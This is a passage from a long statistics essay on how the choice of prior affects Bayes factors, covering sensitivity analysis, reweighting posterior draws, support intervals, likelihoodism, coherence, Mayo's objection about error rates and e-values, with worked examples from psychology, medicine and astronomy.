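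The second criticism is the most damaging. As the sample grows, the threshold for t must keep rising to keep the error rates equal, and raising it requires an enormous increase in τ. With 400 participants and a true effect of 0.4, calibration requires τ to be around 200 standard deviations. Hoijtink and colleagues suggest capping τ at 1, since with large samples both error rates are low anyway. But the cap gives up calibration in large samples and brings back a scale chosen by convention. Hoijtink and colleagues reasonably answer the third criticism by saying that small samples sometimes can't provide the accuracy a researcher wants, as in an ordinary power analysis.

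The two sides also disagreed about what the default prior represented. Hoijtink and colleagues had quoted the statistician Leonard Savage's remark about trying to make the Bayesian omelette without breaking the Bayesian egg, meaning that default priors avoid stating anyone's beliefs. Morey, Wagenmakers and Rouder answered that their priors are subjective, but not personal. In *On making a Bayesian omelet* (R-bloggers, 2015), Morey quotes their case for a "consensus prior", which approximates the view of a reasonable researcher at some distance from the question. Scientists argue to convince others, so a prior that expresses only their own beliefs is of limited use.

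Hoijtink and colleagues replied that such a prior is "more default than subjective", because it ignores the direction Bem predicted and puts too much weight on large effects. They are right about the scale-1 prior in Bem's case, but a narrower, one-sided consensus prior could answer their objection.

Hoijtink returned to the problem in 2022 with four Bayes factors for testing a point null. With the recommended default scales, the Bayes factor was usually biased for or against the null, and the direction and size of the bias were unpredictable. Hoijtink proposes choosing the scale so that the data favour the null by 19 to 1 when the observed effect is exactly zero. A reader who starts with even odds would then give the null a probability of 95%.

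For the normal mean, the penalty for width must then be 1/19, which gives nτ² = 360. The prior scale τ is 2.68 with 50 measurements and 0.27 with 5,000. This is Bartlett's suggestion of shrinking the prior in proportion to 1/√n, with the constant fixed. It makes Bayes factors comparable between studies of different sizes, because BF10 depends only on z and passes 1 at z = 2.43, a p-value of about 1.5%. But under this rule, a study of a million people with an estimated effect of zero provides no more evidence for the null than a study of 50 with the same estimate. Hoijtink acknowledges that the number 19 needs discussion and that the proposal doesn't solve every problem.

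### The same data under seven rules

The table shows seven of these rules applied to the normal mean, for 50 measurements with z = 2 and for 5,000 with z = 2.5. All the rules except the first are equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, so the table gives the scale each rule implies.

| Rule | Scale, n = 50 | BF10 | Scale, n = 5,000 | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Cauchy | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.36 |
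| Unit information | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Intrinsic prior, one imaginary measurement | 1.41 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 0.23 |
| Fractional, b = 1/n | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Fractional, b = 1/√n | 0.35 | 2.09 | 0.12 | 2.59 |
| Test statistic, three standard errors | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.042 | 5.27 |
| 19 to 1 at zero effect | 2.68 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 1.19 |

With 50 measurements, every rule gives a result that Kass and Raftery would call hardly worth mentioning. With 5,000, the intrinsic prior gives "positive" evidence for no effect and the test-statistic rule gives "positive" evidence for an effect. The four rules that keep the scale essentially fixed as the sample grows agree fairly well. All three rules that shrink it favour an effect.

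Bayarri and colleagues' criteria exclude the rules that shrink the scale, because the implied prior never converges to a fixed distribution. Statisticians who use these rules would have to give up benefits such as stable error rates or protection against a prior that is too wide if they accepted the criteria.

Choosing a convention before seeing the data prevents analysts from adjusting the prior to get the result they want. If the prior is proper, the probability of a Bayes factor of at least k against a true simple null also stays at or below 1/k. The convention does not have to be the best one to provide these benefits, but both are lost if researchers can choose among conventions after seeing the results.

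Analysts who agree on a default prior must still choose which hypothesis to test. Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, tested whether taller candidates win a larger share of the vote in US presidential elections. The correlation across 46 elections was 0.39. Their default prior makes every correlation from −1 to 1 equally likely and gives a BF10 of 6.33. If H1 allows only positive correlations, the same prior cut off at zero gives a BF10 of 12.61.

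## Reporting a Bayes factor to readers with different priors

A single Bayes factor is useful only to readers who accept the parameter prior behind it. Kass and Raftery therefore advised computing Bayes factors over a range of priors, which is called a sensitivity analysis. The analyst picks a family of priors, such as all normal priors centred on zero, and reports the Bayes factor for many members of the family.

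The quickest sensitivity check takes two extra calculations. *Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis* (2013) describes the default advice as doubling and halving the main settings of the prior. For 50 measurements with z = 2, an analyst who starts from a prior scale of τ = 0.5 gets a BF10 of 1.73. Halving τ gives 2.24 and doubling it gives 0.99, so the data are inconclusive at all three scales. A plot of BF10 against τ lets readers look up whichever scale they find reasonable, and it also shows the flip point at τ = 0.99, where BF10 crosses 1.

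### Curves and surfaces

A normal prior has a centre as well as a width, and a theory that predicts an effect of a certain size may suggest where to put the centre. The table gives Bayes factors for different centres and widths, using the same 50 measurements, whose mean is 0.28.

| Centre of the prior | BF10, τ = 0.1 | BF10, τ = 0.5 | BF10, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 6.00 | 2.01 | 0.52 |
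| 0.8 | 0.07 | 1.23 | 0.50 |

The prior's centre strongly affects the Bayes factor when the prior is narrow but hardly affects it when the prior is wide. For a reader who confidently expected an effect of 0.3, the data favour that effect over no effect by 6 to 1. For a reader who confidently expected 0.8, the same data favour no effect by 14 to 1.

In *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling*, Franck and Gramacy (2020) propose publishing a plot of this kind, which they call a Bayes factor surface. They simulated 30 data points around a line with a slope of 2.5. An ordinary regression estimates the slope at 2.12, with a p-value of 0.0021. On the surface, narrow priors near 2.12 give strong evidence for a slope, wide priors give equivocal evidence, and narrow priors centered on the wrong values give very strong evidence that the slope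 is zero.

A surface can also show which part of the prior matters. In another example, Franck and Gramacy compared two models of the maths scores of 1,993 students in 100 schools. One model gives each school its own link between socioeconomic status and maths scores, and a simpler one gives each school only its own average. The priors have eight settings, but only one, called g, has much effect on the result. It controls how far the schools may differ from one another, relative to the sampling error in each school's estimates. The value of g that best fits the data is about 7.4, and the Bayes factor at that value clearly favours the model with the links. Published rules for choosing g in ordinary regression, such as setting it to the sample size, give Bayes factors that favour the simpler model. A researcher who followed one of those rules and reported a single Bayes factor would have had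 no sign that the conclusion depended on g.

Franck and Gramacy advise researchers to concentrate on priors for parameters that the hypotheses don't share. Even so, a Bayes factor surface can take a long time to compute. When they tested whether simulated data had heavier tails than a normal distribution, each Bayes factor took 36 minutes, so 200 took about 120 hours. For such problems, they compute the Bayes factor at scattered points and fit a smooth statistical model to estimate it between them.

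### Converting a published Bayes factor

Often there is a cheaper way, because changing the prior doesn't change the likelihood function. Write p_old and p_new for the two parameter priors under H1, and Z_old and Z_new for the marginal likelihoods they give. Then:

Z_new = ∫ P(D | θ) p_new(θ) dθ

= ∫ [p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)] × P(D | θ) p_old(θ) dθ

= Z_old × ∫ [p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)] × p_old(θ | D) dθ

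The last line uses Bayes' theorem, by which the likelihood times the old prior equals Z_old times the old posterior. The new marginal likelihood is therefore the old one multiplied by the average, over the old posterior, of the new prior divided by the old prior. The probability of the data under a point null stays the same, so the same average converts the Bayes factor:

BF10(new) = BF10(old) × average of p_new(θ) / p_old(θ) over the old posterior

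Bayesian software usually represents a posterior as a long list of random draws. If the researchers publish the draws, a reader can do the conversion without the data.

Suppose a paper reports the BF10 of 1.73, calculated with τ = 0.5, and a reader prefers τ = 0.25. The paper's posterior for μ is normal with mean 0.262 and standard deviation 0.136. Five evenly spaced percentiles of this posterior, from the 10th to the 90th, can replace random draws from it.

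| Value of μ | Old prior density | New prior density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| 0.191 | 0.74 | 1.19 | 1.61 |
| 0.262 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| 0.333 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0.436 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The ratios average 1.30, and 1.73 × 1.30 = 2.25. The exact answer is 2.24.

The conversion becomes unreliable when the new prior favours values that the old posterior rarely contains. If the published prior had τ = 0.1 and the reader prefers τ = 1, the same five-point method gives a BF10 of 0.42, while the correct value is 0.99. The narrow prior pulls the posterior down to about 0.09, and half of the correct average comes from the 1% or so of draws above 0.28. The ratio has infinite variance here, so even a long list of draws may give a poor answer. Converting from a wide prior to a narrower one is usually safer, because for normal priors centred on zero the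 ratio can't exceed the old scale divided by the new one. If the published prior allowed only positive effects, readers can't convert the result to a prior that also allows negative ones, because the posterior has no draws below zero.

*Recursive Pathways* recommends this kind of reweighting for moderate changes to the prior, and *Computational approaches for empirical Bayes methods and Bayesian sensitivity analysis* (2012) uses it to estimate large families of Bayes factors. In *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026) address the shortage of draws by treating the prior's width as another unknown. They give the width a uniform prior over the range of interest and fit this extended model once, so that each draw contains both an effect size and a width.

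For any chosen width, they then divide the prior density at that width by the prior density at each draw's own width, and average the results over the draws. The ratio of the averages for two widths gives the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. One ordinary Bayes factor at a reference width turns these ratios into a complete curve. They tested the method on data from one of the laboratories that repeated the pen experiment. The curve stayed within 1–2% of the exact values, even at the edges of the range, and the Bayes factor favoured no effect at every width. When they also varied the prior's centre, they had too few posterior draws to fill in the corner of the surface with narrow priors centred near an effect of 1, so they left it blank.

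### Testing values other than zero

Sensitivity analysis usually keeps the null hypothesis fixed and varies the prior under H1. Samuel Pawel's *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* instead fixes the prior under H1 and computes the Bayes factor in favour of each possible parameter value over H1. Plotting these Bayes factors gives a support curve. The values with a Bayes factor of at least 1 form a support interval, and the data are at least as likely under each of these values as under H1.

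Pawel gives the example of a study in which 48 people flipped coins 350,757 times to test a physical theory that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time. The coins landed on their starting side in 178,079 flips, or 50.8%. With a prior concentrated tightly around 51%, the Bayes factor against exactly 50% is about 10^17. But the support interval, from 50.6% to 50.9%, excludes 51%, and the best-supported value, 50.8%, predicted the data 6.5 times as well as the theory's prior did. Someone who saw only the Bayes factor might still conclude that the theory's 51% was right.

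A support curve also helps readers with other priors. When θ is the only unknown and the prior under H1 is the same for every tested value, the curve is the likelihood function divided by the marginal likelihood of H1, which is constant. Readers can average the curve over their own prior to get the Bayes factor for that prior against the published one. This is the same conversion as before, because the height of the curve at any value is the posterior density divided by the prior density (the Savage–Dickey ratio).

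The support interval still depends on the published prior. In a trial of the drug baricitinib for patients in hospital with COVID-19, the death rate was about 13% lower with the drug, which is an effect of −0.14 on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, with a standard error of 0.064. Eight earlier trials had suggested a much larger effect of −0.56. A normal prior centred on −0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.12 gives a support interval from −0.35 to 0.08, which includes zero. Moving the centre to −0.14 gives an interval from −0.22 to −0.06, which excludes zero. BF10 favours no effect by about 20 to 1 under the first prior and a benefit by about 5 to 1 under the second. Nobody could have chosen the second prior in advance, because it is centred on the observed result, but the comparison shows how much the conclusion depends on the effect the trial's designers expected.

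### Working backwards from a verdict

Reverse-Bayes analysis means starting with a conclusion and working out which prior would lead to it. Pawel traces the idea to I. J. Good's work in 1950 and suggests finding the prior at which the conclusion changes, so that researchers can discuss whether that prior is plausible. Lovric's flip point is an example in which only the prior's width varies.

If we keep the width of the prior in the baricitinib trial at 0.12 and move its centre, BF10 equals 1 when the centre is at about −0.39, which means a death rate 32% lower with the drug. If a reader expected a larger reduction, the trial favours no effect over their hypothesis, and if they expected a smaller one, it favours a benefit. Doctors need no statistical training to discuss whether a 32% reduction was reasonable to expect.

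The answer depends on which feature of the prior the analyst varies. If we keep the centre at −0.56 and change only the width, BF10 never gets noticeably above 1. A reader who saw only that analysis might conclude that no reasonable prior makes the trial favourable to the drug, although moving the centre easily does.

### Exoplanets, case studies and psychology

Astronomers use Bayes factors to decide whether a gas is present in the atmosphere of a planet around another star. Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, point out that astronomers often have no well-motivated priors for how much of the gas there could be. They simulated data from a wave with a sloping trend and compared a model with the slope to one without it. The Bayes factor for the slope was 2,465 with prior standard deviations of 2 and 9.89 with standard deviations of 1,000, although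 the estimates were largely the same.

They then reanalysed the evidence for sulphur dioxide on the planet WASP-39 b and got a Bayes factor of 221 in favour of the gas. Their prior let its abundance range from 10^−11 to 10^−1 of the atmosphere, with equal weight for each power of ten. If the data determine the abundance well within that range, cutting the range to five powers of ten would roughly double the Bayes factor. Thorngren and colleagues acknowledge that other plausible priors could have given a substantially different result. They recommend testing how sensitive the result is to the prior and also reporting measures that depend less on it.

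They also found that many studies wrongly convert a Bayes factor into a number of standard errors, or "sigmas", by running the formula −1/(e p ln p) backwards. The formula gives the maximum Bayes factor for a known p-value, and it can't produce a p-value from a Bayes factor. For example, a highly publicised 3-sigma detection of dimethyl sulphide or a related gas on the planet K2-18 b corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 23. Someone who started with even odds should still see a 4.2% probability that neither gas is there. Some papers give only the sigmas, so their readers can't recover the Bayes factor with confidence or adjust it to another prior.

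Political scientists face a different difficulty in process tracing, which uses documents, interviews and similar evidence to test explanations of a single case. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, imagine a researcher with 12 observations about why a democracy collapsed. Nine point to the country's elites and three to its weak institutions. If the researcher judges the strength of each observation by hand, the Bayes factor in favour of the elite explanation is 156,250, while a more cautious colleague's judgements give 15.

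López and colleagues instead treat the 12 observations as a sample from all the evidence the researcher could have found. The first hypothesis is that more than half of that evidence points to elites, and the rival is that at most half does. If each hypothesis gives equal weight to every share it allows, the Bayes factor is 20.67. If the rival instead puts all its weight on exactly one half, the share most favourable to it, the Bayes factor is 2.73. They propose setting the rival aside if the first Bayes factor is at least 20 and the second is above 1. To try this on six published studies, they had two AI agents classify the evidence, one inclined towards each study's argument and one against it, and counted only the items both agreed on.

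| Subject of the study | Items for and against | Equal weights | Rival at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Wikipedia became trustworthy | 12, 0 | 8,191 | 630 |
| Mass killings in 1960s Indonesia | 14, 3 | 264 | 21 |
| Latin American migration laws | 11, 2 | 154 | 15 |
| A Catholic party in Prussia | 8, 2 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Land reform in Scandinavia | 9, 3 | 21 | 2.7 |
| Norway's 2019 benefits reform | 7, 4 | 4.2 | 0.83 |

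The Norwegian study fails both tests unless one revealing letter counts as several ordinary items. The Scandinavian study only just passes. Its nine-to-three split matches the imagined case, for which López and colleagues also tried other weights. Weights that favour shares near one half under both hypotheses give a Bayes factor of 7.35, which would not be enough to rule out the rival hypothesis. Weights that favour extreme shares give 28.08. Small departures from the model also matter. A correlation of just 0.02 between the observations lowers the Bayes factor from 20.67 to 13.78.

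The figure of 2.73 is the lowest possible only if the first hypothesis keeps its equal weights. If its supporters had instead claimed that at least 90% of the evidence would point to elites, with equal weight on shares from 90% to 100%, the Bayes factor against a rival that puts the share at one half would be 0.49. The same nine observations out of twelve would then count slightly against their hypothesis.

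In psychology, sensitivity analysis is easier because common software can plot the Bayes factor against the prior scale. *A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research* (Heck, Boehm and colleagues, 2023), whose coauthors include Tendeiro and Kiers and their opponents van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers, reports two such analyses. One compares the body mass index of heart patients with and without a distressed personality type. As the scale of the Cauchy prior goes from 0.5 to 1.5, BF10 falls from 0.31 to 0.13, so the evidence for no difference is "positive" throughout. The other tests whether internet therapy for depression is at most slightly worse than ordinary therapy. The Bayes factor in favour of this hypothesis stays between 49 and 105 for scales from 0.3 to 1.5, partly because widening the prior affects both hypotheses.

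According to the review, default priors often lead to similar conclusions over plausible scales. That is true of these two analyses, in which the data are far from the point where the conclusion would change. The review's introductory example is more sensitive to the prior. If 26 of 40 people correctly guess which card hides a picture, the Bayes factor for extrasensory perception is 2.83 with a uniform prior on success rates from 50% to 60%, and 1.16 with a uniform prior from 0 to 100%.

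### What a range of priors leaves out

The analyst chooses the family of priors and its limits. For the 50 measurements with z = 2, the Bayes factor favours an effect under every normal prior centred on zero with τ between 0.1 and 0.5. Extending the range to τ = 100 adds a Bayes factor of 0.010, which favours the null. Hardly anyone expects effects of 100 standard deviations, so adding those priors does little to show whether the result is fragile. If the family is wide enough, it will include priors that favour the null for almost any data. The analyst can also make the family so narrow that it leaves out priors that would reverse the conclusion and that readers should know about. A range is useful only if the analyst gives reasons for its limits, preferably before seeing where the Bayes factor crosses 1.

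Reporting the Bayes factor for a range of priors on the effect does not test the rest of the model. Bartoš and colleagues combined Bem's nine precognition experiments in a single analysis and varied the prior scale for the overall effect from 0 to 2. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect was above 100 at almost every scale. They then repeated the analysis with 36 models, most of which allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The Bayes factor was close to or below 1 at every scale. Either analysis alone would suggest a conclusion that is stable across priors, but the two analyses lead to opposite conclusions.

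Some readers will have priors that no analyst anticipated, such as a theory that predicts an effect of exactly 0.1 or exactly 0.6. The likelihood function is more useful to them than any range, which is a practical argument for Yudkowsky's proposal that papers report it. When there is one parameter and the measurements are roughly normal, the estimate and its standard error are enough. Anyone who knows that the mean is 0.28 and the standard error is 0.14 can calculate every Bayes factor in the first table of this section, as well as the one for the theory that predicts 0.1 or 0.6. The atmosphere model for WASP-39 b has 21 parameters, so nobody can print its likelihood function as a curve. Readers need the data and the code that computes the likelihood, or at least posterior draws from an analysis with priors wide enough to cover their own.

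## What "objective" can mean for a measure of evidence

Readers who have the same likelihood function but different parameter priors can calculate different Bayes factors from it. Whether any of those Bayes factors is objective depends on what the word means. People who call a measure of evidence objective may mean any of four things:

- The data and the named hypotheses fix its value, and the analyst has nothing left to choose.
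- Every analyst who follows an agreed rule gets the same value.
- The analyst's choices are public, so other people can criticise and replace them.
- It has known long-run error rates, so strong evidence for a false claim is rare.

A Bayes factor between two simple hypotheses is objective in all four senses, provided everyone accepts the formula for the data. A Bayes factor that involves a composite hypothesis is objective in at most some of them.

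### The law of likelihood

Likelihoodists are statisticians and philosophers who want evidence to depend only on the data and the hypotheses. They rely on the law of likelihood, which holds that data favour one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under it. Many add that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the data favour that hypothesis. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, an essay on the law's foundations, reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober sees Darwin's arguments for common ancestry as applications of the law. The statistician Richard Royall objected to measuring evidence by how much the data change a hypothesis's probability, because that change depends on a prior that is "generally unknown and/or personal".

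*Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* adds that likelihoods also rest on opinion to some degree. The hypothesis that a coin is evenly weighted gives heads a probability of 1/2 only if we assume, for example, that no machine built to produce heads is throwing it. Scientists usually share such assumptions, so they agree about likelihoods more often than about priors.

The law does not cover composite hypotheses, which give the data no single probability. Some likelihoodists extend it with the generalised likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the data under each hypothesis's best-fitting value. Every analyst gets the same ratio, but as we saw, it can never favour a fair coin over a biased one. It can also contradict a reasonable change of opinion. For HHHHHT the ratio is 4.29 in favour of "biased", yet someone who thinks that any bias must be towards tails should become more confident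 that the coin is fair.

The essay proposes a stricter extension, on which the data favour one composite hypothesis over another only if every Bayesian who accepts the likelihoods, and supposes that one of the two hypotheses is true, would become more confident in the first. The essay proves that this happens exactly when every value in the first hypothesis gives the data a higher probability than any value in the second does.

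Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin lands heads between 55% and 75% of the time, and the other is that it does so between 25% and 45% of the time. The sequence HHHHHT has a probability of at least 2.26% for any coin in the first range and at most 1.01% for any coin in the second. Everyone must therefore agree that these flips favour the first hypothesis, whatever their priors within the two ranges. But their Bayes factors can lie anywhere from 2.2 to 81, so they may disagree widely about the strength of the evidence.

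This rule doesn't settle whether HHHHHT favours "biased" over "fair", because some biased coins almost never produce it. The essay accepts such gaps and doubts that the strength of evidence always has a numerical value. The rule still ranks some results. For example, everyone must agree that 50 heads in 100 flips favours a fair coin over a coin with any one specified bias more strongly than 5 heads in 10 flips does.

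### Evidence relative to a model

Some defenders of Bayes factors give up the idea that the data and the named hypotheses can determine the evidence. In *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015) define evidence as the effect that data have on our evaluation of a theory. On this account, data can support a hypothesis only relative to a rival. Under a model of independent coin flips, the sequence 010101010101 supports a probability of 1/2 for each digit. It can't count as evidence of a pattern, because the model contains no hypothesis about patterns.

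Morey and colleagues imagine two teams who test whether men and women differ in working memory, using 40 people of each sex. Team A uses the default Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.707. Team B uses a prior with two humps, centred on moderate differences in either direction. If the observed difference is 0.2 standard deviations, the data favour "no difference" by 3.0 to 1 for Team A and 4.0 to 1 for Team B. If it is 0.5, the data favour a difference by about 2 to 1 for Team A and 3 to 1 for Team B. Morey and colleagues say that neither team is more correct, and they compare choosing a prior to choosing an experimental method, which also varies between laboratories.

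The comparison with laboratories is fair, but the teams in the example agree about the direction of the evidence and differ by only a third in its strength. When laboratories use different methods and get opposite results, scientists usually want to know why. The two priors for Bem's experiments gave combined Bayes factors that differed about 21,600-fold, and that difference should be explained too.

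Morey and colleagues also argue that Bayes factors depend on the prior no more than other Bayesian methods do, because updating a prior to a posterior means multiplying the prior density at each parameter value by a Bayes factor that compares that value with the whole model. The algebra is right, but as we saw, widening an already wide prior hardly changes the posterior, while it keeps lowering the Bayes factor against a point null, so the two are not equally sensitive to the prior.

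### A narrow hypothesis that does better than a broad one

A measure of support should give a hypothesis at least as much support as any hypothesis that implies it. For example, if a coin is fair, it is not two-headed, so "not two-headed" should have at least as much support as "fair". Statisticians call this requirement coherence too, but it is unrelated to combining batches of data. Lavine and Schervish show that Bayes factors can violate this requirement, as p-values can.

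In their example, a coin is two-headed, fair or two-tailed. Suppose someone assigns these possibilities probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1%, then sees four heads in a row. The table compares each hypothesis with its negation.

| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 49 | 6.1 | 0.125 |
| Not two-headed (fair or two-tailed) | 99 | 6.1 | 0.062 |

The Bayes factor from the flips is 8 to 1 against "fair" but 16 to 1 against "not two-headed", even though "fair" implies "not two-headed". Four heads rule out the two-tailed coin, so the two hypotheses end with the same posterior odds. "Not two-headed" had higher prior odds, so its odds fell further.

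The same data can even give evidence in opposite directions, depending on which probabilities the alternative hypothesis allows. Morey and colleagues imagine that 30 of 50 falling slices of buttered toast land butter-side down. With a prior centred on 1/2, the Bayes factor relative to an even chance is 1.59 for the hypothesis that toast lands butter-side down more often than not, but 0.87 for the hypothesis that allows any probability. The broader hypothesis has the lower Bayes factor because half of its prior is on probabilities below 1/2, under which 30 butter-side-down landings are unlikely.

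*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) quotes Lavine and Schervish's conclusion that a Bayes factor measures "the change in the odds" from prior to posterior. Posterior odds do meet the requirement, as *Is the p-value a good measure of evidence?* (2011) notes, but they depend on the prior odds.

Others reply that the requirement is unreasonable because evidence is a change in belief. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, start from the principle that data are evidence for a claim if they raise its probability and evidence against it if they lower it. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) defends Bayes factors with an example about a subpopulation, and an invented town shows how the argument works. The town has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are left-handed, and a club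 there has 100 members, of whom 10 are left-handed. If a resident picked at random turns out to be left-handed, the probability that this person is one of the club's left-handers rises from 1% to 5%, while the probability that they belong to the club falls from 10% to 5%. The observation is evidence for the narrower claim and against the broader one, and there is no paradox in that.

The reply succeeds if a Bayes factor measures change in support, which is how Lavine and Schervish themselves interpret it. But then a large Bayes factor doesn't show that a hypothesis is well supported overall.

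The requirement applies only when one hypothesis contains the other. The geneticist Alan Templeton argued more broadly that no method should find a special case more probable than the general model that contains it. *About incoherent inference* (2010) responds that testing a point null means giving the null and the alternative separate positive probabilities. The hypotheses "exactly zero" and "some effect" then don't overlap, so either can be more probable.

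### One rule for every analyst

Analysts who use the same default prior get the same Bayes factor, but the main difficulty is that there are many competing rules for choosing the default. Mulder (2026), in *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses*, finds a further problem with the seemingly neutral rule of giving hypotheses equal prior probabilities, as software for comparing several hypotheses often does. The results then depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities.

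Mulder's first example uses an experiment on whether people think a female job applicant suffered discrimination. Two traits of the participants might affect their answers. One analyst compares three hypotheses: that neither trait has an effect, that both effects are positive and the first is larger, and that neither of these is true. Another analyst compares only the hypothesis that neither trait has an effect with the hypothesis that at least one does. Both analysts use the same data and the same type of Bayes factor.

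| Hypothesis | Posterior probability, first analyst | Posterior probability, second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait has an effect | 86% | 97% |
| Both positive, the first larger | 12% | not tested |
| At least one has an effect | not tested | 3% |

The specific ordering gets four times the probability of the broader claim it implies. With the default Cauchy-based Bayes factor, the probabilities are 46% and 19%. This happens partly because the first analyst gave the ordering a prior probability of one third, whereas only about 10% of the parameter prior under "both effects are free to vary" satisfies it.

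Mulder proposes putting one prior on all the parameter values and calculating the prior probability of each hypothesis from it. In the example, "neither" gets 25%, the ordering 2.6% and everything else 72.4%. Analysts who divide the possibilities differently then reach consistent answers, and no hypothesis can become more probable than one that contains it. The drawback is that predicting the ordering correctly no longer raises the hypothesis's posterior probability relative to "neither", although the Bayes factor still reflects the gain. Mulder recommends this approach for analysts who don't want to favour any particular ordering in advance, but they still have to choose the prior that determines these probabilities.

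### Choices that other people can check

Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig suggest that statisticians discuss qualities such as transparency and consensus instead of objectivity. A Bayes factor can be transparent because the analyst writes the parameter prior down as a formula, which anyone with the data can replace. Al-Labadi and colleagues go further and say that analysts should test their subjective choices against the data and replace the ones that fail. Statisticians have methods for detecting a conflict between a prior and the data, such as an observed effect far outside the range the prior made likely.

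Being open to criticism is a weaker condition than being free of personal judgement, and it is the condition that a Bayes factor for a composite hypothesis can meet most fully. But the Bayes factor meets it only if researchers report the prior along with a result such as "BF10 = 5".

### Mayo's objection about error rates

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. A Bayes factor does not account for how often the researcher's procedure would mislead. Mayo concludes that a Bayes factor can be large for a claim that nobody has tested properly.

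One is optional stopping. A researcher who tests a true null and keeps collecting data until p is below 5% will eventually succeed. Mayo says the same researcher can always find strong Bayes factor evidence against the null. That is true if the alternative is set to the best-fitting value, as in Mayo's calculation, or if the prior is improper. It is false if the null is simple and the researcher fixes a proper prior in advance, because the 1/k limit then holds however the researcher decides to stop. Mayo says the limit applies only when both hypotheses are simple, but only the null has to be.

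Another is searching through the data. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher checks 20 separate subgroups of patients and reports the best result. With 50 measurements in each subgroup and a normal prior with τ = 0.5, each subgroup has about a 0.5% chance of giving a BF10 of 10 or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 10%, but the reported Bayes factor is the same as if the researcher had checked only that subgroup.

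Mayo's remaining example leaves the relevant rival hypotheses out of the comparison. If someone sees one white swan, the Bayes factor for "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black" is infinite, but against "half of swans are white" it is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

#### The Bayesian answer

Many Bayesians accept that error rates don't affect a Bayes factor and deny that they should. They appeal to the likelihood principle, according to which the likelihood function contains all the evidence that the data provide about the parameters. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose Bayesian account of severe testing is Mayo's main target, agree that a Bayes factor stays the same whether or not the experimenter planned when to stop. Royall similarly held that the probability of misleading evidence matters when someone designs a study but not when they interpret its results. Mayo answers that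 this assumes the likelihood principle, which is in dispute.

The likelihood principle is a better defence of optional stopping than of the subgroup search. The principle applies to all the data, and a reader who sees only the best of 20 results doesn't have them.

Bayesians can account for the search more directly, through the parameter prior. Before seeing the data, the researcher could have claimed only that the drug works in one of the 20 subgroups, without knowing which. If each subgroup is equally likely to be the one, the Bayes factor for that claim is the average of the 20 separate Bayes factors. If the best is 10 and the other 19 average 0.5, the result is (10 + 19 × 0.5)/20 = 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. The reported 10 was correct only for someone who had named that subgroup in advance.

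Some Bayesians would instead assign a low prior probability to a hypothesis found by searching. Mayo objects that the search weakens the test, not how believable the claim is. Spreading the parameter prior over the subgroups meets this objection better, because it changes the Bayes factor itself. Both this approach and the error rates that Mayo defends require the researcher to disclose the search.

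The swan example shows that a Bayes factor measures the evidence for a hypothesis relative to a rival, which Morey and colleagues accept. Mayo is right that a Bayes factor gives no reason to believe a hypothesis when neither it nor its rival is plausible.

### Betting against a null hypothesis

An e-value, a measure that averages at most 1 when the null is true, is meant to provide error rates while keeping some of the advantages of the Bayes factor. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a bet. A gambler who doubts that a coin is fair starts with $1. Before each flip, the gambler splits all the money between heads and tails, and gets back double whatever was on the side that comes up. If the coin is fair, no strategy makes money on average, and the probability of turning $1 into $20 is at most 1/20. A gambler who does so has therefore either been lucky or been betting on an unfair coin.

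The final wealth is the e-value. For HHHHHT it depends on the strategy:

| Share of the money on heads | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| Always 5/6 | $4.29 |
| Always 3/4 | $3.80 |
| Always 1/2 | $1.00 |
| Always 1/4 | $0.05 |
| (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2) | $1.52 |

These amounts are also Bayes factors. Always putting 5/6 on heads corresponds to a simple alternative in which the coin lands heads 5/6 of the time, and the strategy in the last row corresponds to a uniform prior on θ. Anyone who picks one of these strategies before the first flip has the same protection against being misled by a fair coin, but the evidence they report ranges from $0.05 to $4.29.

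The same holds for a normal mean. If the estimate is z standard errors from zero and the analyst bets on a true effect of δ standard errors, the e-value is:

E = exp(δz − δ²/2)

The guarantee does not require a correct prior, but the size of the e-value depends on the alternative the analyst bet on. With z = 2, the e-value is 4.5 for δ = 1, 7.4 for δ = 2, 1.0 for δ = 4 and 0.08 for δ = 5. In the example with 50 measurements, these values of δ correspond to effects of 0.14, 0.28, 0.57 and 0.71 standard deviations. Chugg and colleagues list this dependence as a main objection to e-values and answer that p-values and Bayes factors also leave choices to the analyst.

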